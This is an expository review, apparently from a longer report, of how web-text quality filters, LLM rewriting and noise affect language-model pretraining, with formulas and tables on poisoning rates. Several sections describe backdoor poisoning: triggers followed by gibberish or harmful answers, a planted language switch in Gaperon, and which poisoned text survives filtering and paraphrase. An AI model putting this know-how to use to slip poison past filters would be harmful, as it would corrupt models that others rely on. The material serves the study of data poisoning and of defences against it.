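The training examples for these classifiers have no true-or-false labels. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, mostly the text's style, layout, and source. A confident explanation of something false therefore has much in common with a forum post that explains something correctly.

Penedo and colleagues show that filtering helps, but not what the score measures. Nait Saada and colleagues investigated this with models of 350 million parameters. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most good sets, the models' loss on the good set fell at first and then rose again, and for two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. This happens because the formula can give a page a high score for being rare on the web,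 even if the page isn't typical of the good set.

Nait Saada and colleagues also devised a test of whether a quality score measures cleanliness. If it does, a model trained on high-scoring text should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This was true when they mixed clean and corrupted documents themselves, but not when classifiers selected the subsets. They conclude that the classifiers measure something closer to similarity of style or subject.

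*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found the same tendency in individual pages. A fastText classifier trained on the same good examples as in DataComp-LM gave many well-written, informative pages a 0% probability of being good. It had apparently learned to classify news articles, and other formats that don't look like questions and answers, as ordinary web text.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of style more directly by having a language model change the presentation of 100,000 web pages while keeping the information. They scored both versions with three educational classifiers, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu. Average scores rose for all three, from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 out of 5, and 5% to 7% of pages went from a clear rejection to above the usual cut-off of 3. With the FineWeb-Edu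 classifier, scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

This is a weakness, but scoring a tidier page higher isn't necessarily a mistake. Clear presentation may make the same information easier for a model to learn, which is one reason developers rewrite text. Also, more than 90% of the pages didn't cross the cut-off.

Part of the problem is the ratings the classifiers learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 pages by the same criteria the language model had used. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after restyling, so the typical gap may be smaller.

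Better human judgement might not fix this, because Li and colleagues found that people's opinions of a page's quality are of limited use in identifying good training data. Developers therefore choose filters by the benchmark scores of the resulting models, which can be high even if a filter leaves falsehoods in the data.

In one example from Graf and colleagues, a page with a simulated comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every filter, and its quality score was almost 300 times the cut-off for its topic.

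A filter that scores individual lines rather than whole pages could in principle catch more. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes one, trained on labels from a language model. Such a filter could remove a line of gibberish from under a good article, but it would probably miss a fluent false sentence, which looks like an ordinary one. The paper also favors a classifier that errs towards keeping bad lines, because deleting good ones wastes useful data.

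### What rewriting removes and what it keeps

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. The method, which Graf and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper on rephrasing the web, turns messy pages into clear prose, for example in the style of an encyclopedia. The new model then trains on the rewritten text, sometimes alongside the original.

Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives rewriting. They took pages that had already passed the quality filters and inserted one of four kinds of poisoned text into each. They then split the pages into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one separately. Finally, they checked for remaining poison with either a simple text search or a second language model as judge.

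| Planted text | Pages tested | What the researchers looked for | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one firm is better than its rival | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

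Rewriting removed almost all of the gibberish and the repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. A faithful paraphrase changes wording but preserves meaning, so it repeats false claims and drops random characters, which have no meaning. Similarly, the content of the harmful answers survived in 70% of the pages, although the triggers mostly disappeared.

These numbers come from one model with one prompt, and another rewriter might keep more or less of the planted text. The first three kinds were meant for backdoors, but the result for random characters probably also applies to gibberish without a trigger. The researchers didn't test word salad, filler or faulty code. A rewriter might drop a scrambled sentence or turn it into a fluent one with a different meaning.

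Rewriting protects a corpus from gibberish only if the developer leaves out the original page. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier pipelines filtered text before rewriting it. Reversing the order would let more weak pages pass, because rewriting would give them a style that classifiers score highly. In either order, a false claim that passes the filter reaches the model in clearer prose than the original.

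### The cost of strict filters

A strict filter also discards good text. According to Penedo and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu contains much more about education and history than FineWeb does, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting general web text, Reddit posts, and tweets in African American English.

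*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialects and colloquial language. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks because the filter defined good text too narrowly. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between removing noise and keeping rare knowledge, since automatic filters can mistake unusual but useful documents for bad ones. Developers can reduce filter bias by giving each topic its own cut-off, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

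Developers of large models also need enough text left after filtering. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Several of the 2026 models described earlier trained on 12 trillion tokens or more, so their developers can't filter as strictly as researchers who train small models on a few hundred billion tokens, unless they repeat the text many times or find more elsewhere. Olmo 3 dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic after the earlier steps, whereas DataComp-LM's best filter dropped 90%.

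A stricter filter doesn't always reduce the poison rate either. If a share a of the poisoned tokens passes, and a share c of the clean ones, then the poison rate after filtering is

ε′ = εa / [εa + (1 − ε)c].

A quality filter lowers the poison rate only if poison passes less often than clean text. Suppose the poison rate is 0.1% before filtering and 9% of the clean tokens pass, about the same as in FineWeb-Edu. If the poison is gibberish and 1% of it passes, the rate falls to 0.011%. If it is fluent, educational-sounding text and half of it passes, the rate rises to 0.55%.

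## How damage grows with the share of poison

Suppose attackers' text makes up a share ε of the training tokens after deduplication and filtering. Some of it may only displace useful text, which is called dilution. Other text teaches the model to predict the wrong words. These two kinds of damage grow differently with ε, and whether a small ε matters depends largely on this difference.

### Text that only takes up space

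A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of its training run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fitted values are A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69. Only the middle term depends on D.

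Text that teaches the model nothing reduces the effective data size from D to (1 − ε)D. If the developer trains on the same total number of tokens as before, the loss rises by

ΔL = (B/D^β) × [(1 − ε)^(−β) − 1] ≈ βε × B/D^β.

At 15 trillion tokens, a little more than several 2026 models used, D^β is about 4,890 and the middle term is 0.084 nats. If 10% of the tokens are useless, the term grows by a factor of 0.9^(−0.28) = 1.030, and the loss rises by about 0.0025 nats. The rise is 0.00024 nats at 1% useless text and 0.000024 nats at 0.1%. Useless text would have to fill about a third of the corpus to raise perplexity by 1%.

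The example is useful only for estimating orders of magnitude. Its constants are old and come from runs of 5 billion to 400 billion tokens, so the example's 15 trillion is almost 40 times the largest run. Developers also clean their data differently now.

Regardless of the constants, the damage from dilution should be nearly proportional to ε and should shrink as the training run grows. At 10 billion tokens, 10% useless text would raise the loss by 0.019 nats, about eight times as much as at 15 trillion. This larger effect helps developers who look for bad data with small trial runs. A developer can also undo dilution completely by training on more of the same mix, which takes 11% more tokens when 10% of the text is useless.

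Bad text at least dilutes the training data, and it can do more damage than that. In the experiments described earlier, repeated text made up a tenth of the tokens but wasted a third of the computation.

### A scaling law with data quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the formula:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data get worse. In the experiments, Q was the share of documents that the researchers left intact. The exponent γ measures how strongly the loss depends on data quality, and the researchers estimated it by training models on deliberately damaged data.

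They ran the test on two tasks, next-token prediction and translation. For the first, they trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4, Google's web corpus. At each size they damaged 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50% of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They ran each combination on three different samples of text, which made 63 runs. Another 63 runs trained a translation model with 133 million parameters on 500,000 to 2 million English-German sentence pairs. In these runs they replaced half the tokens in the damaged pairs with padding, a filler token that carries no content.

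| Task | Replacement for half the tokens | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Random tokens | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.98 |
| Translation | Padding | 0.263 | 0.185 | 0.70 |

In next-token prediction, if 30% of the documents were damaged, the model did about as well as if it had trained on the other 70% alone. This follows from the formula of Subramanyam and colleagues. Its term D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective data size is D × Q^(γ/β), and γ/β is almost exactly 1. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion for this task, which they base on γ being well below 1 in both tasks, that effective data size falls more slowly than quality and that models are more robust to moderate corruption than simple theories predict.

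Damaging 30% of the documents reduced the effective data by about 30%, even though half the tokens in each damaged document were still the original ones. If those tokens had kept their value, the loss would have been only 15%. The loss was therefore about twice the number of random tokens, probably because random tokens spoil the context in which the model reads the tokens around them. Padding did less harm. With half of the sentence pairs damaged, the translation model still did as well as it would have on about 61% of the data.

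The fitted constants also imply that the damage shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Damaging 10% of the documents raises the predicted loss by 0.041 nats at 100 million tokens, 0.017 at 1 billion and 0.007 at 10 billion. For loss on text from outside the training source, the ratio γ/β was somewhat lower, at about 0.84. Model size was constant within each task, so the experiments don't show whether larger models are damaged more. They also included no damage level between zero and 10%, so applying the law at a poison rate of 0.1% assumes that it keeps its shape there.

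Even in theory, wrong text can reduce the effective amount of data by far more than its share. A classical result covers learning to sort examples into two classes when a share η of the labels have been flipped at random. With D examples, the effective data size is D × (1 − 2η)². Flipping 10% of the labels leaves the equivalent of 64% of the data, whereas deleting those examples would leave 90%. The result assumes that the learner corrects for the flips, which a language model cannot do explicitly during pretraining.

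### Why the damage might grow with ε²

More data from the same mix can make up for poison that only dilutes the clean text. It can't make up for poison that teaches the wrong thing, because the model that best fits the mix is then different from the one that best fits clean text. How much worse that model does on clean text depends on how far the poison moves the best fit.

We can picture the loss on clean text as a bowl, with the model's parameters as the position inside it. Training on clean data takes the model to the bottom. Poison shifts the point where training ends by a distance proportional to ε, the poisoned share of the data. The bowl is almost level near the bottom, so a small shift barely raises the clean loss. The increase is proportional to the square of the shift, and therefore to ε².

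With a single parameter θ, the calculation takes two lines. Let the clean loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and let the poison's loss have slope g at the bottom of the bowl. For small ε, the loss on the mix is lowest at θ = −εg/h, and there the clean loss has risen by

½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h).

Halving the share of poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The damage is divided by the curvature of the loss, so poison does the most damage in flat directions, where clean data do little to determine the parameter's value.

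*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves the general version for any number of parameters. If the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction at the clean optimum, the damage follows a whole-number power of ε, normally 2.

Suppose a certain phrase is followed by "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time in clean text, but always by "tea" in the attacker's text. If the attacker supplies 1% of the phrase's appearances, the best prediction for the mix is 50.5% "tea" and 49.5% "coffee", which raises the loss on clean text by only 0.00005 nats. At 2%, the loss rises by 0.0002 nats, four times as much.

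Now suppose the attacker's text continues the phrase with "gravel", which never follows it in clean text. At 1% poison, the best prediction gives "gravel" a probability of 1%, and the clean loss rises by 0.01 nats, 200 times as much as in the first case. At 2% it rises by 0.02 nats, so the damage grows in proportion to ε. The square rule fails here because the clean loss has no minimum at any finite score for "gravel". A model would have to lower that score without limit to reach a probability of exactly zero. If "gravel" followed the phrase once in 10,000 clean cases, damage would again grow with the square of ε, but only while the attacker's share stayed well below one in 10,000.

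The rule also assumes that the clean model is at a minimum of the evaluation loss, which pretrained models usually are not. Developers stop training while the loss is still falling, and the text they evaluate on differs somewhat from the text they train on. Away from a minimum, a small change in the weights changes the loss in proportion to its size, so the damage has a term that grows with ε as well as one that grows with ε².

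### Five small models and a measured exponent

Halder and colleagues also measured the damage. They trained models on C4 text with various poison rates, trained a clean model with the same design and the same number of tokens for comparison, and calculated the relative rise in perplexity on clean held-out text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

For small changes, Δ nearly equals the rise in loss in nats. The table's last column gives the part that dilution alone would account for, calculated from the 2022 constants.

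| Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Dilution from 1% poison (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 8.7 | 64 | 0.0019 |
| 388 | 12.8 | 33 | 0.0017 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 28 | 0.0017 |
| 774 | 16.5 | 21 | 0.0016 |
| 1,287 | 39.9 | 31 | 0.0012 |

The researchers used two kinds of poison, both imitating a chat between a user and an assistant. The user's message contained a fixed trigger, one unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant replied either with random characters or with a French translation of the first 300 tokens of an English document. The researchers left the clean documents whole and inserted poisoned sequences between them until they reached the set number of poisoned tokens. Because they were looking for general damage and not a backdoor, they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do.

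Perplexity on clean text rose with the poison rate throughout the range they tested, for both kinds of poison. The rise approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

with an exponent a that was not a whole number. The exponent also wasn't a constant. It began near 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones.

The value of a matters because experiments use high poison rates, while an attacker would be limited to low ones. The next table shows the effect of different exponents, assuming only for illustration that a poison rate of 10% raises the loss by 0.01 nats. It also includes the dilution example at 15 trillion tokens for comparison.

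| Poison rate | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | Dilution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.0032 | 0.001 | 0.00032 | 0.0001 | 0.00024 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000024 |

When the exponent a is 2, misleading text that makes up 1% of the data does less damage by misleading the model than by displacing clean text, so at low rates an attacker gains almost nothing by making the text misleading. When a is 0.5, the damage at 0.1% is a thousand times as large as when a is 2.

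The experiment doesn't show how harmful poison without a trigger would be. A trigger is a marker that lets a model keep the gibberish separate from its other predictions, as the models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mostly did. Scrambled sentences spread through ordinary-looking pages have no such marker and could do more harm per token.

Repetition may have had the opposite effect, causing some of the measured damage by itself. The researchers drew their poison from a pool of 100,000 sequences. If one pool served a whole run and its sequences averaged 500 tokens, it held 50 million tokens, and a 1% poison rate in the largest run would have used each sequence about eight times.

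The comparison also includes the effect of dilution, since a poisoned model was trained on fewer clean tokens than its clean counterpart. But dilution alone would give an exponent of almost exactly 1 in every model, so it can't explain exponents that drift up or down.

### Rare patterns and finite training time

Halder and colleagues propose that a combination of rare patterns and limited training time produces a fractional exponent, which a smooth, bowl-shaped loss can't explain.

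Much of what a model can learn is in patterns that each occur seldom, such as unusual words, subjects or constructions. A learner that ignores everything beyond some cutoff τ of rarity misses part of this knowledge, but it also ignores much of the poison. Raising the cutoff recovers more clean knowledge and lets in more poison. Suppose that the error from missing knowledge shrinks as τ^(−u) and the error from poison grows as ε × τ^v. The two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/(u+v)), and the total error is then proportional to ε^(u/(u+v)). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

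a = 2u/(u + v).

For example, if u = 1 and v = ½, then a is 4/3, and a tenth of the poison does about a twentieth of the damage. If rare patterns hardly mattered, u would be very large and a would be close to 2 again.

The researchers calculated exactly how damage grows with the share of poison for a simplified learner, a linear regression in which each example informs only one parameter. The sizes of the examples have a heavy tail, meaning very large values are rare but not negligible. The chance of a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means a heavier tail. The learner uses the best cutoff for the given amount of poison. The result depends on the number of examples per parameter.

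| | Many examples per parameter | Few examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at cutoff τ, up to constants | (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)² | τ^(−q) + ετ² |
| Exponent a with the best cutoff | 2 − 2/q | q/(q + 2) |
| a for q = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a for q = 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

With many examples, every parameter receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it to an error of about ετ, or ε²τ² when squared. With few examples, most parameters receive no poison, but a share proportional to ε receive a poisoned example and almost no clean ones to dilute it. Each of those parameters is off by about τ, so the total squared error is about ετ². Simulations with q between 1.5 and 4 matched both exponents.

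The researchers warn that a language model could move from the first situation to the second as ε shrinks. Unless the tails are extremely heavy, the damage would then fall more slowly than before, and extrapolating from an exponent measured at high poison rates would understate the damage at low ones.

In the researchers' experiments, the power law held up better at low poison rates in the larger models. They suggest this is because stronger models have more data for each parameter that matters. By raw count, however, the smallest model had 64 tokens per parameter and the largest had 31. The explanation therefore depends on an "effective" number of parameters and of examples, and they haven't measured either.

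A language model has no explicit cutoff, but the researchers argue that stopping training after a time T works like one. By then, the model has covered a share 1 − e^(−hT) of the distance to the best value in a direction with curvature h. At T = 10, it has learned a direction with curvature 1 almost completely and one with curvature 0.01 only to about 10%. Longer training learns more of the flat, low-curvature directions, where the researchers place the rare patterns, but poison also moves the parameters furthest in those directions.

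This account gives a fractional exponent only if a large share of the directions is very flat. The researchers tested that in a model of 168 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. They estimated that the share of directions with curvature below x shrinks as about x^0.33 for small x, so lowering x tenfold only roughly halves the share. Part of the measurement was numerically unreliable. With this value, and neutral assumptions for the unmeasured quantities, their formula gives an exponent of about 1.14, which is much closer to proportional damage (an exponent of 1) than to damage that grows with the square of the poison share (an exponent of 2).

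The step from this theory to the measured curves is weak. Their formula for the damage to a language model after training time T has the form

ΔL ≈ ε × F(T) + ½ε² × I(T)².

F(T) collects the effects of the parameters not being at the minimum of the loss, and I(T) measures how far the poison has moved them. The fractional exponent appears only when the training time equals the crossover time, when the two parts balance, and that crossover comes later for smaller ε. The researchers assume their runs were about that long, but they compared all poison rates at the same training time, so most of the runs can't have been at their own crossover.

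At a fixed time, the formula is the sum of a part proportional to ε and a part proportional to ε². If both parts raise the loss, the formula's slope on a log-log graph lies between 1 and 2, with or without rare patterns. For example, if damage is proportional to ε + 100ε², it grows by a factor of 2.7 when the share of poison rises from 0.5% to 1%, and by a factor of 3 from 1% to 2%. An experimenter could easily fit a power law with a = 1.5 to those points. The exponents above 1 in the larger models may therefore need no special explanation, but the falling exponents in the smaller models do, because the formula can't give a slope below 1 at a fixed time unless one of its parts lowers the loss.

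The researchers say their proposed mechanism for language models is plausible but may be incomplete and may not be the only one, and they call for more experiments at low poison rates. Their theorem about smooth bowls and their exact solution for the simplified learner don't depend on the results of those experiments.

### Whether larger models suffer more

At the end of training, larger models had both a higher slope, a, and a higher intercept, log C, in the fitted line. Halder and colleagues interpret this as larger models being more sensitive to poison. Dilution would have the opposite effect, because larger models usually train on more tokens and lose less when the same share is useless.

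But a model whose line is steeper and has a higher intercept can still be damaged less at low poison rates. Suppose a small model follows Δ = ε and a larger one follows Δ = 3 × ε^1.3. At a poison rate of 10%, the larger model's perplexity rises by 15% and the smaller one's by 10%. At 1%, the larger model's rises by 0.75% and the smaller one's by 1%. At 0.1%, the larger model's rise is less than half the smaller one's. If the real lines cross in this way, a large model could be more sensitive than a small one in a laboratory test at high poison rates and less sensitive at any rate an outsider could reach.

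The comparison across sizes also mixes size with training time. The researchers set the length of each run with a formula from 2020,

D = 20 billion × (N / 1.3 billion)^0.37,

which gives about 19.9 billion tokens for the largest model. Its actual run was 39.9 billion tokens, twice as long. Since the exponent and the intercept both drift during training, some of the difference between the largest model and the others may come from the longer run. The four smaller models followed the formula, so the comparison among them is cleaner, but it covers only a sixfold range of sizes.

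Studies of planted behaviour find that larger models learn it more readily. The training data for *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models, included text that switched from English to French or German after a trigger of three Latin words. Each poisoned sample appeared once among trillions of training tokens. All three models learned the switch, and the larger ones responded to the trigger more accurately. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from less exposure.

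A model that learns quickly from a few examples is easier to backdoor, but it may also be better at keeping poisoned text separate from the rest, which would protect its general quality. The second study concerns fine-tuning, where there is far less clean text to dilute the poison than in pretraining. Neither result shows whether a larger model would lose more quality on ordinary English at the same poison rate.

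## Random noise and ordinary low-quality text in training

The poison Halder and colleagues used had a trigger, which may have helped the models distinguish it from ordinary text. Other researchers have trained models on bad text with no trigger. They weren't studying attackers and mostly wanted to know how much bad web text harms a model. Their results range from a 0.2% rise in loss to a twentyfold drop in the number of facts a model can store.

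### Random tokens in a GPT-2-sized model

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture. Their clean data was OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They added long runs of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and made about 100 of those tokens more frequent because real garbled pages also contain some symbols more often than others. The random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the mixture.

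Loss on clean held-out text rose by about 0.2% at 5% noise and by about 1% at 20%. If the clean loss is about 3 nats, these increases are 0.006 and 0.03 nats, which raise perplexity by roughly 0.6% and 3%. Training never broke down, and the gap in loss was even smaller when the researchers compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text.

The long training probably made the noise look less harmful. Each run lasted 300,000 steps of 655,360 tokens, or 197 billion tokens, so the clean model went through its corpus about 25 times and the model with 20% noise went through the clean text about 20 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeats are worth much less by then, so the gibberish displaced little useful training. Noise did more harm to a larger model, with 774 million parameters, that trained for only 100,000 steps. With 5% noise, its loss was 0.02 nats higher after 10,000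 steps, 0.03 higher after 50,000 and 0.01 higher at the end.

The noisy models also predicted arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles better than the clean model. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make a model more robust, as it sometimes does for image models. Alternatively, the clean model may have fitted OpenWebText too closely after so many passes over it. Nobody has tested either explanation. The researchers trained only one small model for each kind and level of noise, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the smaller gaps.

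The researchers then froze the models and trained small classifiers on their internal representations of text, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. With a simple linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% for the models with 1%, 5% and 20% noise. The paper's abstract warns that random noise may hurt such tasks, but that warning is based on a drop of about 1.5 points in a model trained with a different kind of noise, where 5% of the tokens came from a narrow band of the vocabulary. That model had a lower loss on clean text than the model with 5% ordinary random noise, yet its average accuracy was only 69.8%. With a slightly more complex classifier, it scored 71.1%, about the same as the clean model. Accuracy didn't follow loss, but these results are weak evidence that noise harmed the model.

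### Why a model can set gibberish apart

Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that random text and real text share no contexts. After a run of random tokens, the next token is always random, and after a real sentence it never is. The loss on the mixture then splits into two separate parts,

L_mix = ε × L_noise + (1 − ε) × L_clean.

For the ideal predictor described earlier, the attacker's weight w would be zero in every ordinary context, so gibberish wouldn't change its predictions on real text.

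A real model has a limited number of parameters and may have to give up some accuracy on clean text to predict the noise better. Suppose that it lowers its typical probability for the right token in clean text by δ, and that this raises its typical probability for the right token in noise by δ/k. Random tokens are almost impossible to predict better than by chance, so the sacrifice gains very little and k is large. The researchers prove that the trade doesn't pay as long as

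ε ≤ k × p_n / (p_c + k × p_n),

where p_c and p_n are the typical probabilities that a clean model gives to the next token in clean text and in noise.

The proof doesn't fully explain the results. With a clean loss of 2.9 nats, p_c is about 0.055, and a model that spreads its guesses evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has a p_n of about 0.00002. Noise at 5% would then be harmless only if k were at least 145, and noise at 20% only if k were at least 690. The researchers measured a k well above one but don't report whether it reached these values. Their theory also describes the best possible fit and leaves out how training reaches it.

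Still, separation clearly helped. If 5% of the tokens after every ordinary context were ones that never follow it in clean text, like "gravel" in the earlier example, the clean loss would rise by about 0.05 nats. Ru and colleagues observed about an eighth of that rise. As their theory predicts, noise from the narrow band was also easier to learn than fully random noise, and it harmed the model's performance on clean text less.

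The assumption holds best for pages of pure gibberish. It holds less well for word salad, because short runs of its words also occur in normal text. It fails when noise appears in the middle of a real page, because the model then has to predict normal words right after nonsense.

### Random sequences in short training runs

Guo and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on C4, replacing varying shares of the training sequences with random tokens while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. They ran each setting three times and measured loss on clean held-out text. The table shows their average results after 10,000 and 20,000 training steps and an estimate of how much of the damage comes from dilution (having less clean text). The estimate assumes that each doubling of clean data lowers loss by the same amount, calculated from the two clean runs.

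| Random sequences | Loss after 0.66 billion tokens | Loss after 1.31 billion tokens | Rise over clean at 1.31 billion | Estimated rise from dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 | | |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 | 0.150 | 0.121 |

About four fifths of the damage at each level would therefore come from dilution. In the bottom row, a model trained on 1.31 billion tokens, half of them random, had a loss only 0.029 nats higher than a model trained on the same amount of clean text alone (0.66 billion tokens). The rest of the damage may come from the model fitting the noise, or from each update containing fewer real sequences.

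These losses agree fairly well with those of Ru and colleagues. Noise at 20% raised the loss of the GPT-2-sized model by about 0.03 nats, which is between the values for 10% and 30% in the table.

The two studies differ more on other tests. Guo and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 1.6 billion tokens and tested them on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage from the wider context. Perplexity on that word rose from 114 without noise to 130 at 5% noise and 160 at 15%. The same models' accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 62.7% to 61.6% at 15% noise, which is within the spread between runs. Whether a developer finds serious harm can therefore depend on the test. For the smaller models, 10% noise made no difference on LAMBADA, but 50% roughly doubled perplexity.

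### A synthetic warm-up

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted a way to make models tolerate noise. Before each model saw any text, they trained it briefly on artificial sequences from 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, which carry a running memory from one token to the next. These networks had random, untrained weights. Their output looks like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it.

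For the 1-billion-parameter model, the warm-up took 65 million tokens, about 4% of the later training. It lowered the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats at the tested noise levels. At 15% noise, the warmed-up model reached the ordinary model's final loss with 49% fewer tokens of natural text. An equally long warm-up on C4 helped much less, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Much of the warm-up's benefit is unrelated to noise. In the 160-million-parameter models, the warm-up lowered the loss by 0.024 nats on clean data and by 0.057 at 50% noise. After twice as much training, the gains fell to 0.021 and 0.031. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or more, so the 49% saving may not carry over to a full-length run.

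The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism that decides how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. As training went on, ordinary models gave increasing attention to earlier corrupted tokens when processing a corrupted token. Warmed-up models soon did this less. Guo and colleagues think that ordinary models waste some of their training by treating the noise as a pattern to learn. This is compatible with the idea that models learn to distinguish gibberish from ordinary text, because a model has to use earlier tokens to detect gibberish. Learning to do so may account for some of the harm that noise does early in training.

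Two further versions of the experiment used finer damage. One shuffled tokens within windows of 32, and the other overwrote spans of 5 to 20 tokens with random ones. The warm-up reduced the loss in both, most of all for shuffled tokens, which resemble word salad more than the other kinds of damage do.

### Noise that makes training fail

A bad enough dataset can ruin a training run. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, and no run without noise diverged at any model size.

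The kind of noise strongly affected how often training failed. Random tokens from the full vocabulary, like those of Ru and colleagues, caused the fewest failures, and tokens from a set of only five caused the most. It made little difference whether those five were common or rare in normal text. Inserting noise between real tokens did more harm than overwriting them. With the most harmful combination, no run of a 540-million-parameter model diverged at 30% noise, but all 20 did at 70%.

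Deeper models failed more often. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of its 20 runs at only 5% noise. Making models wider instead of deeper had much less effect. These runs covered about 5 billion tokens of a schedule meant for 15 trillion, so a full run would have far more time to fail.

In the diverging runs, the raw attention scores grew so large that the model attended almost entirely to single tokens. QK-layernorm, a simple rescaling step inside the attention mechanism, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. In stable runs without QK-layernorm, loss on clean tokens still rose with the amount of noise, so Zhang, Garg and colleagues recommend cleaning the data first.

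An attacker would find this hard to exploit. Noise at 5% of the Olmo 3 mix would take almost 300 billion tokens. Pages dense with the same few tokens break training most easily, but they are also among the easiest to recognise, and the filters' rules against excess symbols and repetition would probably catch many of them.

### Filler that reads like knowledge

The most alarming result comes from readable text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how many facts a model can store by training it on invented biographies. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and the other details are random. The researchers know how many bits of information the facts contain, so they can calculate from the model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored.

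A model trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, while one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. A biography contains roughly 50 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could store about 2 million biographies after 100 exposures to each.

They then mixed in filler, so that one eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn and seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other invented people. They trained for eight times as long, so the model still saw each useful fact 100 times. Capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20, from about 2 million people to 100,000 in the example above. Dilution does not explain the drop, because the filler displaced none of the useful text.

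Showing the model the useful facts more often restored most of its lost capacity, but slowly. After 300 exposures, its capacity was still 3 times lower than that of a model trained without filler for 100 exposures. It was 1.5 times lower after 600 exposures and 1.3 times lower after 1,000, by which point training had taken 80 times as long as for the model without filler.

The assumption of separate contexts can't explain this result. A person's name is a nearly unique context. Each person in the filler appeared at most 0.2 times on average, and each useful person 100 times, so the filler would hardly have misled an ideal predictor. But a biography's style doesn't indicate whether that person will appear again, so a real model probably devotes some of its learning to people who appear only once.

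Two variations support this reading. When the filler came from only 1,000 people, so the same facts kept recurring, it did no harm, presumably because the model could learn it quickly. When the researchers put a special token at the start of each useful biography, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures shrank from 20 times to 2 times. With 300 exposures, the model matched one that had seen the facts 100 times without any filler. The model learned to retain the text after the token without any explanation of what the token meant.

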